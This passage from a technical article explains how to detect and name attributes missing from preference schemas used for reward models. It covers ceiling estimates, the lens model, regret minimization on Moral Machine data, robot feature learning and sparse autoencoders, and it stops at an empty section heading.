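A long list with adjustable weights may also do well just because it is flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how poorly a model fits made-up data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) discusses both measures together. At a minimum, a developer should measure the schema's accuracy on pairs not used to set its weights.

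### Estimating the ceiling

One way to estimate the ceiling is to ask several people about the same pair, but the rate at which they agree can be lower than the ceiling. Suppose 80% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair. A model that always picks the popular response is right 80% of the time, but two random people agree only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time. Now suppose people are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two random people would again agree 68% of the time, but no model could be right more than 68% of the time.

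In general, if two people agree at a rate $A$, the ceiling lies in the range

$$A\;\le\;\text{ceiling}\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\right).$$

If a schema has 66% accuracy and raters agree 68% of the time, the explained share could be anywhere from 53% to 89%. More raters per pair would narrow this range by showing whether the disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in a few.

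Developers also need to check which pairs an agreement figure covers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses. Agreement beyond chance was 0.489 out of 1. It rose to 0.878 after the team kept only the three most similar verdicts for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart or there was no clear winner. This filtering makes sense for training data, but a ceiling based on the higher figure would be too high for unfiltered pairs.

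The other method is to train a flexible model on the whole responses and the same judgments, then test it on new pairs. A better model might exist, so this model's accuracy is a lower limit on the ceiling, and the estimated share that the list explains is an upper limit. The method needs a lot of data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used it on millions of moral choices about self-driving cars and found that a neural network predicted worse than simple models on small samples but better on large ones.

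The comparison is fair only if the schema and the flexible model learn from similar data. Zhang and colleagues report that reward models with separate attribute scores often do worse than single-score models, and they blame the shortage of good attribute ratings. With matched data, the difference can be small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model on all five HelpSteer attributes, which scored 92.4 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and another on helpfulness alone, which scored 93.0.

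In the HUMAINE project, people talk to two anonymous models and compare them, a method described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Participants compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and also pick an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 clear choices up to June 2026. Prolific tried to predict the winner from features of the conversation, such as length, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy stopped at about 66%, whether Prolific predicted the winner directly or first predicted the four dimensions and then combined them. How to interpret that figure can depend heavily on the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, which is unknown.

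Going through the four dimensions loses nothing if the ceiling is 66%, but the explained share is only 53% if the ceiling is 80%. The direct predictor can't show which ceiling is right, because it used the same features and would miss the same things. A language model that read both conversations in full improved accuracy by only about a point, which is some evidence for a low ceiling. Prolific argues that accuracy is naturally limited because a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's five ratings. But a share of variance and a rate of correct choices are on different scales. If the ratings were normally distributed, a factor that explained 65% of a rating's variance would predict its direction correctly about 80% of the time.

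### Do two raters share something the list misses?

Psychologists who study judgment have a test that doesn't require estimating the ceiling. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how people infer something they cannot see from cues they can. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on an inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' measured IQs was 0.47.

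Ledyard Tucker published an equation in 1964 that splits such a correlation into a part that runs through the cues and a part that doesn't. The same equation works for two raters who judge the same responses, with the listed attributes as cues:

$$r_{12}=G\,R_1R_2+C\sqrt{(1-R_1^2)(1-R_2^2)}.$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two raters' judgments. A separate linear regression on the listed attributes predicts each rater's judgments, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the correlations between each rater's predicted and actual judgments. $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, which is 1 if both raters give the attributes the same relative weights. $C$ is the correlation between the two raters' residuals.

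Suppose the list predicts each rater at $R=0.8$ with the same weights. The part that runs through the list is then $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and the square root is 0.36. If the raters correlate at 0.64, $C$ is zero and the list accounts for all their agreement. If they correlate at 0.80, then

$$C=\frac{0.80-0.64}{0.36}\approx0.44.$$

The raters' judgments tend to differ from the list's predictions in the same direction on the same responses, so the raters share something that a linear model of the listed attributes does not capture. Careless or random ratings could not produce this correlation if the raters worked independently.

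The list accounts for 64% of the variance in each rater's judgments. If a correlation of 0.80 between raters means that they share 80% of the variance, the list explains 64/80, or 80%, of that shared variance. Another 16% of the total variance is shared but not captured by the linear list, and the remaining 20% is specific to each rater.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 settings in which people predicted some outcome from cues. In these studies $C$ compares a person's errors with the outcome, not with another person's errors. $C$ averaged 0.05 overall, 0.03 when the experimenters supplied the cues, and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference as a sign that people used information the researchers had left out of their models. The overall average may be a little low, because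 the meta-analysis counted $C$ as zero for the many papers that didn't report it.

A positive $C$ doesn't prove that the list omits something. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that it can also arise when people use listed cues nonlinearly. For example, two people planning the walking tour might both reject anything beyond a certain distance. Verifier errors have the same effect, because a wrong attribute score shifts the list's prediction for both raters in the same direction.

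A $C$ of 0 doesn't prove that a list is complete either. One rater may like jokes in an answer as much as the other dislikes them, or the list may already predict an unlisted attribute that usually accompanies a listed one. Small samples can also hide a correlation. People in the meta-analysis made an average of 88 judgments each, which gives $C$ a standard error of about 0.1. This is small enough to detect a correlation of 0.44 but not one of 0.05.

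### What regressions on fixed lists have found

In *HelpSteer2*, correctness and helpfulness are so closely correlated that correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness. Coherence has a correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness, down from 0.63 in the original HelpSteer data, and complexity has a correlation of 0.18. Stronger models wrote the newer responses, most of which were coherent, so differences in coherence could explain less of the variation in helpfulness even if people cared about it as much as before.

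These figures probably overstate how much the list explains. The same annotators rated the attributes and overall helpfulness, so a good impression of a response could raise every score. The single factor that explains 65% of the variance in Prolific's ratings looks like a similar halo effect.

Even an overall rating doesn't reproduce people's choices exactly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators rate the overall helpfulness of two responses and then choose between them. The difference in ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when the two ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. A missing attribute is an unlikely explanation, because overall helpfulness leaves nothing out by definition. A five-step scale is too coarse to separate two responses that are both fairly good.

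In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built a reward model from the length of a response and 13 named features, including factuality, readability and bias. A language model scored responses on each named feature from 1 to 10, and a logistic regression found the weights that best predicted people's choices in 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) later tested these 14 features with GPT-4 as the scorer. They predicted people's choices 68.9% of the time on HH-RLHF, which contains responses from AI assistants, and 65.9% of the time on SHP, which contains replies written by people.

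Neither paper estimates a ceiling. On HH-RLHF, the list's explained share would be 76% if the ceiling were 75%, and 54% if the ceiling were 85%. There is a little evidence of a gap on SHP, where a list of 50 features generated automatically in *Dataset Featurization* reached 67.9%. But on HH-RLHF, the longer list did slightly worse than the original 14 features.

One of the 14 features is helpfulness, which is close to an overall judgment of the response. Go and colleagues used it alone to choose the best of 16 responses. Another language model preferred the chosen response to a random one 70.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% when all 14 features were used. That difference is about the size of the standard errors. A general feature like helpfulness can increase the share of people's judgments that a list explains without identifying what people care about, so a developer looking for omissions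 should also measure that share without it.

Regressions can also pick up things that a designer would leave out on purpose. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) covers 29 properties of responses in real conversations and finds that people are less sensitive to errors than one might hope and favour responses that support their own views. Prolific found that the more flattering answer's odds of winning rose by 33% for each standard deviation of extra flattery, or by 12% after adjusting for differences in overall model quality. A schema that gives flattery no weight will explain less of people's judgments, but few people would want to add flattery to it.

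A regression that allows for differences between models also gives a rough test of whether the list leaves something out. Arena, which ranks models by public votes, runs a regression with one coefficient for each model and others for response length, headers and lists. A developer could include every listed attribute in such a regression. If the models' coefficients remained far apart, the models would differ in some way that affects people's choices and that the attribute scores don't capture.

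### Checking the other four explanations

A developer can test whether the weights are wrong by refitting them to people's choices and measuring accuracy on new pairs. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. A reward model combines its internal features with one set of weights. The standard set picked the more user-friendly response only 50.6% of the time, while another set on the same features was right 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% is the best result from 100 candidate sets on a small test, but luck alone would probably have produced only about 65%. The features already contained the information needed, but the standard set gave it too little weight.

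One set of weights may not suit every kind of prompt, so it helps to fit weights for each kind separately. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), the coefficient for reasoning and nuance was 1.04 across all conversations but 0.77 in those without a set topic. Weights may also differ between people. Prolific found that participants tended to judge in the same style each time, but their past judgments barely helped predict which model they would choose.

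If new weights don't close the gap, the formula may be too simple. Adding interactions lets the effect of one attribute depend on another, so that good sights don't matter when the walk is too long. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, as Agrawal and colleagues counted more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions in their data. A decision tree or small neural network given only the attribute scores can search for useful combinations instead. If it predicts judgments on new pairs better than the weighted sum does, the scores contain information that the sum doesn't capture. With four attributes scored from 0 to 4, as in HelpSteer, there are only 625 possible combinations of scores, so a developer with enough data could look up the average judgment for each.

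The scores may be wrong, which a developer can check by rescoring with a different verifier or with human raters. Go and colleagues fitted their regression twice, using scores from two different language models. Readability had a weight of 0.18 with GPT-3.5 and −0.12 with the smaller Flan-T5, and the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.25 to 0.04. People's choices hadn't changed, so these differences came from the scoring. *From Weights to Words* (2026) recommends comparing responses in pairs rather than scoring them one at a time, because a model's use of a numerical scale can drift. Its method has the model compare each pair in both orders and keeps only the answers that agree. If people rescore the attributes, different people should give the holistic judgments, or the halo effect will make the list seem to explain more than it does.

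Finally, the developer can show the same people the same pairs again after a delay. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often judge identical cues differently, and that some people are less consistent than others. If a rater often reverses her choices, even a schema built just for her can't predict them well. If each rater is consistent but they disagree with one another, individual schemas could still predict their choices well, but a shared one couldn't. Prolific had not run this test, so it doesn't claim that the choices it failed to predict were noise.

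In an invented example that uses the checks together, a schema starts with 64% accuracy, and the developer first estimates a ceiling of 80%.

| After this check | Accuracy | Ceiling | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 80% | 47% |
| Refit the weights | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Add interactions | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Rescore the attributes | 72% | 80% | 73% |
| Repeat the judgments | 72% | 76% | 85% |

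The gap shrinks from 16 points to 4. Missing attributes might account for those 4 points, but so might verifier errors that rescoring failed to correct. Missing attributes could also matter more than the gap suggests, because the refitted weights may include part of their value, as the weight on clarity included part of the value of calmness.

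## How can the unexplained part be turned into a named attribute?

A developer can't tell from the gap between a schema and its ceiling which attribute to add, but can look for it in the cases the schema gets most wrong. If a schema scores medical answers on correctness and clarity, the developer can collect the answers that patients liked much less than their scores predict. Most of them may turn out to be alarming, which would make calmness a candidate for the list. Statisticians have used a model's errors, or residuals, to improve it since at least the 1960s.

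In a large dataset, the simple model's worst errors are often due to chance, and a developer who tries to explain them may add attributes that nobody cares about. Agrawal and colleagues designed Scientific Regret Minimization to avoid this. They train a flexible model on the same judgments, then look for cases where the simple model disagrees with the flexible model, rather than with people's recorded answers. "Regret" refers to errors on predictable cases.

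### Why the largest errors mislead

Let $f(x)$ be the average judgment people would give of case $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the schema's prediction. A recorded judgment is $y=f(x)+\epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The developer wants to know the true residual, $f-g$, but can observe only the raw residual, $y-g$. Since $y-g=(f-g)+\epsilon$, squaring and averaging gives

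$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon(f-g)\big]+\sigma^2 .$$

The middle term is zero because the noise is unrelated to the case. The average squared raw residual is therefore the average squared true residual plus the noise variance. If the two terms in that sum are equal, the raw and true residuals have a correlation of about 0.71.

A developer reads only the top of the list, where noise matters most. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of 1,000 residuals caused by noise alone is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of a million is about 5. Residuals caused by a missing principle need not grow with the number of cases. Such a principle usually shifts many cases by a similar amount, so its effects sit further down the list, below the largest residuals caused by noise.

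A flexible model can filter out much of the noise, because it learns from many similar cases at once. Let $\hat f(x)$ be its prediction. Agrawal and colleagues call $\hat f-g$ the smoothed residual, and its average square is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)(\hat f-f)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big].$$

The last two terms have replaced $\sigma^2$. Agrawal and colleagues therefore prefer smoothed residuals when

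$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)(\hat f-f)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]<\sigma^2 .$$

More data reduces the flexible model's error but not the noise in each judgment, so a large enough dataset should bring the error below the noise. In a simulation, Agrawal and colleagues drew noisy points from a polynomial curve, then fitted a linear model and a neural network. Once the network's error fell below the noise, the smoothed residuals tracked the true residuals better than the raw residuals did.

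The condition is not quite sufficient, because it compares only the sizes of the residuals, and smoothing helps only if the flexible model has learned what the schema is missing. Suppose the true residuals have a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from calmness and 1 from an unrelated attribute, and the noise variance is 1. If the flexible model has learned the other attribute but not calmness, the left side is $-6+3=-3$, which easily meets the condition. Yet the smoothed residuals have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true ones, compared with 0.89 for the raw residuals.

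Nobody can check the condition directly because $f$ is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues switched to smoothed residuals once the network predicted new cases better than the simple model did.

### Finding a missing principle in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It has collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups are drawn from 20 types of character, including children, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. A group may be crossing legally, crossing illegally or crossing where there is no signal.

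Their simple model scores each group by adding two sums:

$$V=\sum_i n_i u_i+\sum_j s_j p_j .$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$, and $u_i$ is the value of each one. In the second sum, which covers moral principles, $p_j$ is 1 if principle $j$ applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ is the principle's strength. The model started with two principles, one penalizing a group for crossing illegally and the other penalizing it if the car must swerve to save it. Their strengths and the 20 character values make 22 parameters. The probability that a player saves the left group is $\sigma(V_{\text{left}}-V_{\text{right}})$, the same formula that reward models use for pairs of responses.

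The flexible model was a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters. Its 42 inputs were the 20 character counts for each side, the side the car was on and the crossing signal. The simple model used the same facts, but the network could combine them in any way.

The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 people who saw it chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in all of them between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because if the true rate were 17%, the standard deviation for 649 independent answers would be about 1.5 percentage points. A recording fault or a flood of repeated answers seems more likely than a principle that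 favours pets. The dilemma stayed at the top of the list of raw residuals in every later round that Agrawal and colleagues report.

| Dilemma | People | Killed the humans | Simple model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four humans in the car's path, or a dog and three cats | 649 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| An old woman and a pregnant woman crossing illegally, or a dog and a cat crossing legally | 924 | 5.1% | 59.1% | 25.8% |
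| One human crossing illegally, or one animal crossing legally | 2,541 | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

The dilemma in the second row had the next largest raw residual. The simple model was wrong about it, but its error was probably smaller than that residual. In 12 similar dilemmas, between 14.7% and 35.8% of people chose to kill the humans, which fits the network's prediction better than the 5.1% recorded for this one.

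The last row shows the largest smoothed residual. The next four largest also came from dilemmas with a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally. Most people swerved and hit the animal, as the network predicted. The simple model predicted the opposite because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), lists individual cases from a slightly smaller set of decisions. When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally, 77.9% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7% and the simple model 41.1%.

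Changing the two penalties alone would not have fixed this without making other predictions worse, because people do care about the law when both groups are human. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favours humans in any dilemma between humans and animals. Another cluster of large smoothed residuals suggested a principle that favours the young over the old.

### Four rounds of new features

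The game's designers had built six contrasts into the dilemmas without telling the players, including humans against animals and old against young. Agrawal and colleagues added all six in the first round. This shows that the method can find principles known to be relevant, but it is weaker evidence that it can find unknown ones. In the second round, they added contrasts the designers had not planned, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, and split the age contrast into finer ones. In the last two rounds, they let these contrasts interact with the crossing signal and the direction of the car.

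| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 22 parameters | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Round 2: more contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so chance is 0.5. The original model was 0.314 above chance and the network 0.333, so the original model already had about 94% of the network's gain over chance, even though it lacked the principle that people put humans before animals. The explained share can be high despite a large omission if the omission matters in only some kinds of case. A developer should also calculate the share separately for each kind of prompt and check how far off the worst groups of predictions are.

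The final model has more than 200 features. Every feature has a name, and Agrawal and colleagues call the model entirely interpretable, but the individual weights can be misleading. A man has a value of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, so the two seem almost equal, but a separate humans-against-animals feature has a weight of 1.034. Adding an attribute to a schema can likewise change what the old weights mean.

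A statistical search without human judgment did worse than the first manual round. Agrawal and colleagues started with 1,562 features, made up of the simple model's features and their two- and three-way interactions, and repeatedly removed those whose weights could plausibly be zero. After 14 passes, 181 features remained and the AUC was 0.819. The search failed because "humans against animals" depends on all the characters at once, so a model would need interactions among at least 20 inputs to express it. A person who reads five dilemmas can see the pattern immediately. People are also better able to reject a pattern that predicts well only because of the data collection method.

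### Testing the new principles on new people

Anyone who studies enough residuals will find some patterns by chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore ran preregistered experiments to test three of theirs, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

One experiment tested whether criminals are an exception to the principle of saving humans before animals. After the first round, the model made too many errors on dilemmas with criminals and animals, because players protected criminals less than other humans. In the experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 65% saved the criminal, compared with 87% to 89% for the other three. People saved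 the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant.

A separate experiment tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. People chose between a child and an old adult, or between the same two with another adult on each side. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that the extra adults would make a difference only when the child's side was crossing illegally. They found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where they predicted one, and in one of the eight where they predicted none.

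The direction of the effect is less clear. In the original game, when the car was heading for the child's side and the characters were male, adding adults reduced the share of players who saved that side from 64% to 52%. In the paper's results for the new experiment, the share rises from 64% to 71%. Either the column headings are swapped or adding adults had the opposite effect on the new participants. The paper's test detects a difference in either direction, so a significant result doesn't show which explanation is right.

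The remaining experiment tested what people assume when there is no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people treated that person as about halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. They treated men and large people as closer to illegal pedestrians. When the car was heading for a man and the alternative was a woman, 14% saved him if there was no signal, compared with a midpoint of 25% between the legal and illegal cases. All eight predictions in this experiment held.

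The experiments confirm that residuals can reveal real regularities in people's choices. As with flattery, a schema shouldn't necessarily include these regularities, since few people would want a car programmed to value someone less for being large.

### What the network could not find

Every feature that Agrawal and colleagues added was a combination of the 42 inputs. For example, the character counts already showed whether a dilemma set humans against animals. The study therefore found errors in how the simple model combined known facts, but it could not have found an attribute that nobody had recorded. If some pedestrians had been looking at their phones and the dataset didn't mention it, the network could not have learned that players cared. The effect would have become part of $\epsilon$, and smoothing would have removed it along with the noise.

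A flexible model trained only on a schema's attribute scores has the same blind spot. To reveal that calmness is missing, it must read the full responses, as a reward model does. The developer can then go through these steps:

1. Fit the schema's weights to people's judgments, and train the flexible model on the same judgments.
2. On new pairs of responses, find those where the two models disagree most.
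3. Read these pairs and look for a quality that the preferred responses share.
4. Write a definition of that quality, score all the responses on it and refit the weights.
5. Check the new schema on pairs that played no part in the search, then repeat.

Reading text is harder than reading lists of pedestrians because two medical answers can differ in dozens of ways. The next attempts to develop the method used language models to read the text.

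### Automating the search

Few researchers have millions of judgments on their exact topic. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* offers a substitute, Centaur, which is a language model trained on data from many psychology experiments. In one demonstration, the researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of how people chose between products. They turned the explanation into a mathematical model, looked at cases that Centaur predicted correctly and the mathematical model did not, and revised the mathematical model until it predicted as well as Centaur.

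The researchers still had to find the pattern themselves. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) calls this step the "method of staring" and automates it too. In the paper's test, people chose between two fictional products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time when their ratings of the two products differed. A program collected the choices that Centaur predicted better than a simple model by at least a set margin. It sent these choices and the simple model's code to another language model, Qwen3-32B, and asked for an improved model.

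After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. AIC measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. The best new model reached 71.7. Several of the new models use a similar rule, which adds up the experts' ratings but gives extra weight to the most reliable expert.

This rule is a better formula for the same four ratings, not a new attribute. The only product information Qwen3-32B received was the ratings, so it couldn't have discovered that people cared about price. The experiment shows that a language model can turn a list of errors into a readable rule, but not whether it can reliably name a missing attribute when the evidence is hundreds of long responses.

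### When a robot cannot explain a push

Roboticists worked on a similar problem at about the same time, but with much less data. A household robot can't collect a million judgments to detect that its owner cares about something new, and may have only a single push on its arm as evidence.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup across a table. The robot scores possible movements on a fixed list of features, such as efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a person pushes the arm, an ordinary learning method assumes that the push is about one of these features and changes that feature's weight. If the person wants the cup kept upright, which isn't on the list, the robot learns a false preference about distance from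 the table.

Their method asks how efficiently the push changed the known features. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push it down. Someone who twists the arm may also lower the cup a little, but there would have been a much easier way to do that, so the person probably had another aim. Let $u$ be the push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot's confidence that its features can explain the push is

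$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and $\lambda$ represents how much people mind the effort. Take $k=7$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose that a push has a squared size of 5. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 4, the confidence is 3.5. If it is 1, the confidence is about 0.9, because most of the effort did nothing that the robot's list can account for. (The sizes are invented.)

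To learn what counts as low confidence, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct particular features and calculated the confidence estimate $\hat\beta$ with those features on or off the robot's list. Confidence was significantly higher when the feature was on the list. In a later study with another 12 people, the robot used these results to estimate how likely its listed features were to explain each push, and changed its weights less when they probably didn't. This reduced errors when the relevant feature was missing and made no significant difference when it was present.

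Unlike smoothed residuals, the alarm depends only on the known features, so the robot can detect that something is missing even if it has no sensor for it. But a known feature can hide a missing one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to move the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, but distance from the body was not on the robot's list. From one starting position, some of these movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop. A weight on clarity can absorb the value of calmness in the same way. More varied demonstrations helped, because some people took a path that avoided their bodies but passed close to the laptop.

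False alarms are also possible. The robot measured the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the highest-scoring movement lowered the cup immediately and kept it low. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot scored as a poor attempt. One demonstration was often not enough to identify the feature, but all 12 together were.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that ignores pushes it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't learn what the person wanted. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person then teaches the missing feature separately, before the robot decides how much weight to give it.

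The person teaches the robot the missing feature by moving its arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For distance from a laptop, she might start directly above the laptop and move outwards until she is comfortable. She doesn't have to give any numbers. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along the way, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A path with 31 positions gives 465 comparisons, and ten paths give 4,650. A small neural network learns the feature from them with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Training also encourages all the starting points to have the same high value and all the end points the same low value. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original push to adjust that weight.

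In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) tested teaching a missing feature separately on three tasks, each with one missing feature. They compared this method with a neural network that received the known features and learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Teaching the missing feature separately gave a more accurate reward with every amount of data they tried. It still did so when the teachers were 12 novices moving a simulated arm with a mouse.

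When the robot had to combine three features taught by novices, the advantage disappeared. A badly taught feature can be a poor basis for a reward, so the designers suggest checking whether a new feature explains the person's original correction before accepting it. The designers also told participants which features to teach, whereas people at home would first have to work out what was bothering them. A quality such as comfort may also be too abstract to demonstrate by moving the robot's arm.

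The robot can also learn only attributes that depend on its inputs, which in these experiments were the positions of the arm and nearby objects, and the orientation of the hand. If a person wanted the robot to move more slowly when the coffee was hot, her pushes might reveal that something was missing, but the robot couldn't learn about temperature from any number of demonstrations without a way to measure it.

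### What followed in robotics

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combined three types of human input and outperformed the earlier method of learning from missing features whenever one or more features were missing. The test used a simulated human teacher that already knew the correct reward, so it doesn't show which method is easier for people to use.

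Language models later made it possible to name the missing feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a description of the task and two movements: the one a person had demonstrated and the best one according to the robot's current list. They asked it to name the feature most likely to explain the difference, then write code to measure it. The robot added the feature, learned new weights and compared its new movement with the demonstration. If the two still differed too much, it repeated the process.

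The method did well on simple tasks. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible movement and 1 the best, it scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three small mazes after the goal had moved, and 0.90 when a robot arm had to avoid a laptop. However, the stopping rule in the simulated tests compared movements on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't know. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the movements instead.

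A feature can also be on the list and still have no influence because people never demonstrated it clearly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who keeps a coffee cup upright and avoids obstacles, but passes the laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In their model, the probability of a movement $\tau$ is

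$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects what she does, so no analysis of the same movements can separate indifference from inattention.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares the variation with simulations in which a robot either pursued or ignored each feature, and a language model helps rule out features that are irrelevant to the task. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In tests on simulated and real arms, these targeted requests recovered people's preferences better than random requests or passively collecting more data.

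The same ambiguity can arise when a developer fits a schema to preference data, as it did for coherence in *HelpSteer2*. Showing people responses that differ mainly in the doubtful attribute would help resolve it. But Merker and colleagues assume someone has already supplied a list of candidate features, so their robot can't ask about a feature nobody has thought of.

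## Can missing attributes be found in preference data without a list?

Preference data can supply candidate attributes that nobody has thought of. A program can look for differences that recur between responses across thousands of pairs, describe each one in words, and check whether it predicts people's choices. A developer might discover this way that medical answers vary in how alarming they are.

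### From pairs of responses to named features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for attributes without a list in three steps. First, an embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's captures how the two differ, but none of the numbers has a readable meaning on its own.

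To find readable differences, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each record as a combination of a few reusable parts called features. Its encoder calculates a value $z_j$, called an activation, for each of 32 features and sets the smaller ones to zero, which leaves about four per pair. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original difference $e_\Delta$ from the activations that remain:

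$$e_\Delta\approx\sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j .$$

Here $d_j$ is a set of 1,536 numbers that the network learns for feature $j$. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt difference. Because the network uses only about four features for each pair, the error is lowest when each feature represents a common difference, such as bullet points in one response and paragraphs in the other. The activation is positive if response A has more of the quality and negative if response B does.

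Many autoencoders work slightly differently. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a version whose training penalises large activations instead of limiting how many remain. Researchers who study the inside of language models may also need tens of thousands of features, but Movva and colleagues found that using more than 32 made features overlap and hardly improved predictions.

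The second step is to name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs with very high activations for a feature and writes a short description of how the responses differ, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times, using different pairs each time. A smaller model then reads 300 new pairs and marks which response fits each description better, if either does. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the activations. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that fidelity could plausibly be due to chance. For votes from Arena, 22 of the 32 features passed. A description can pass with a fairly weak correlation, so it may cover only part of what activates the feature.

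People's choices come in only at the third step. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Without this control, a feature such as "gives examples" might predict choices only because longer answers contain more examples and people often choose longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert each coefficient into a change in how often a response wins. On Arena, for instance, headings, lists and bold text raise it by 19 percentage points at equal length.

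### How well the features predict choices

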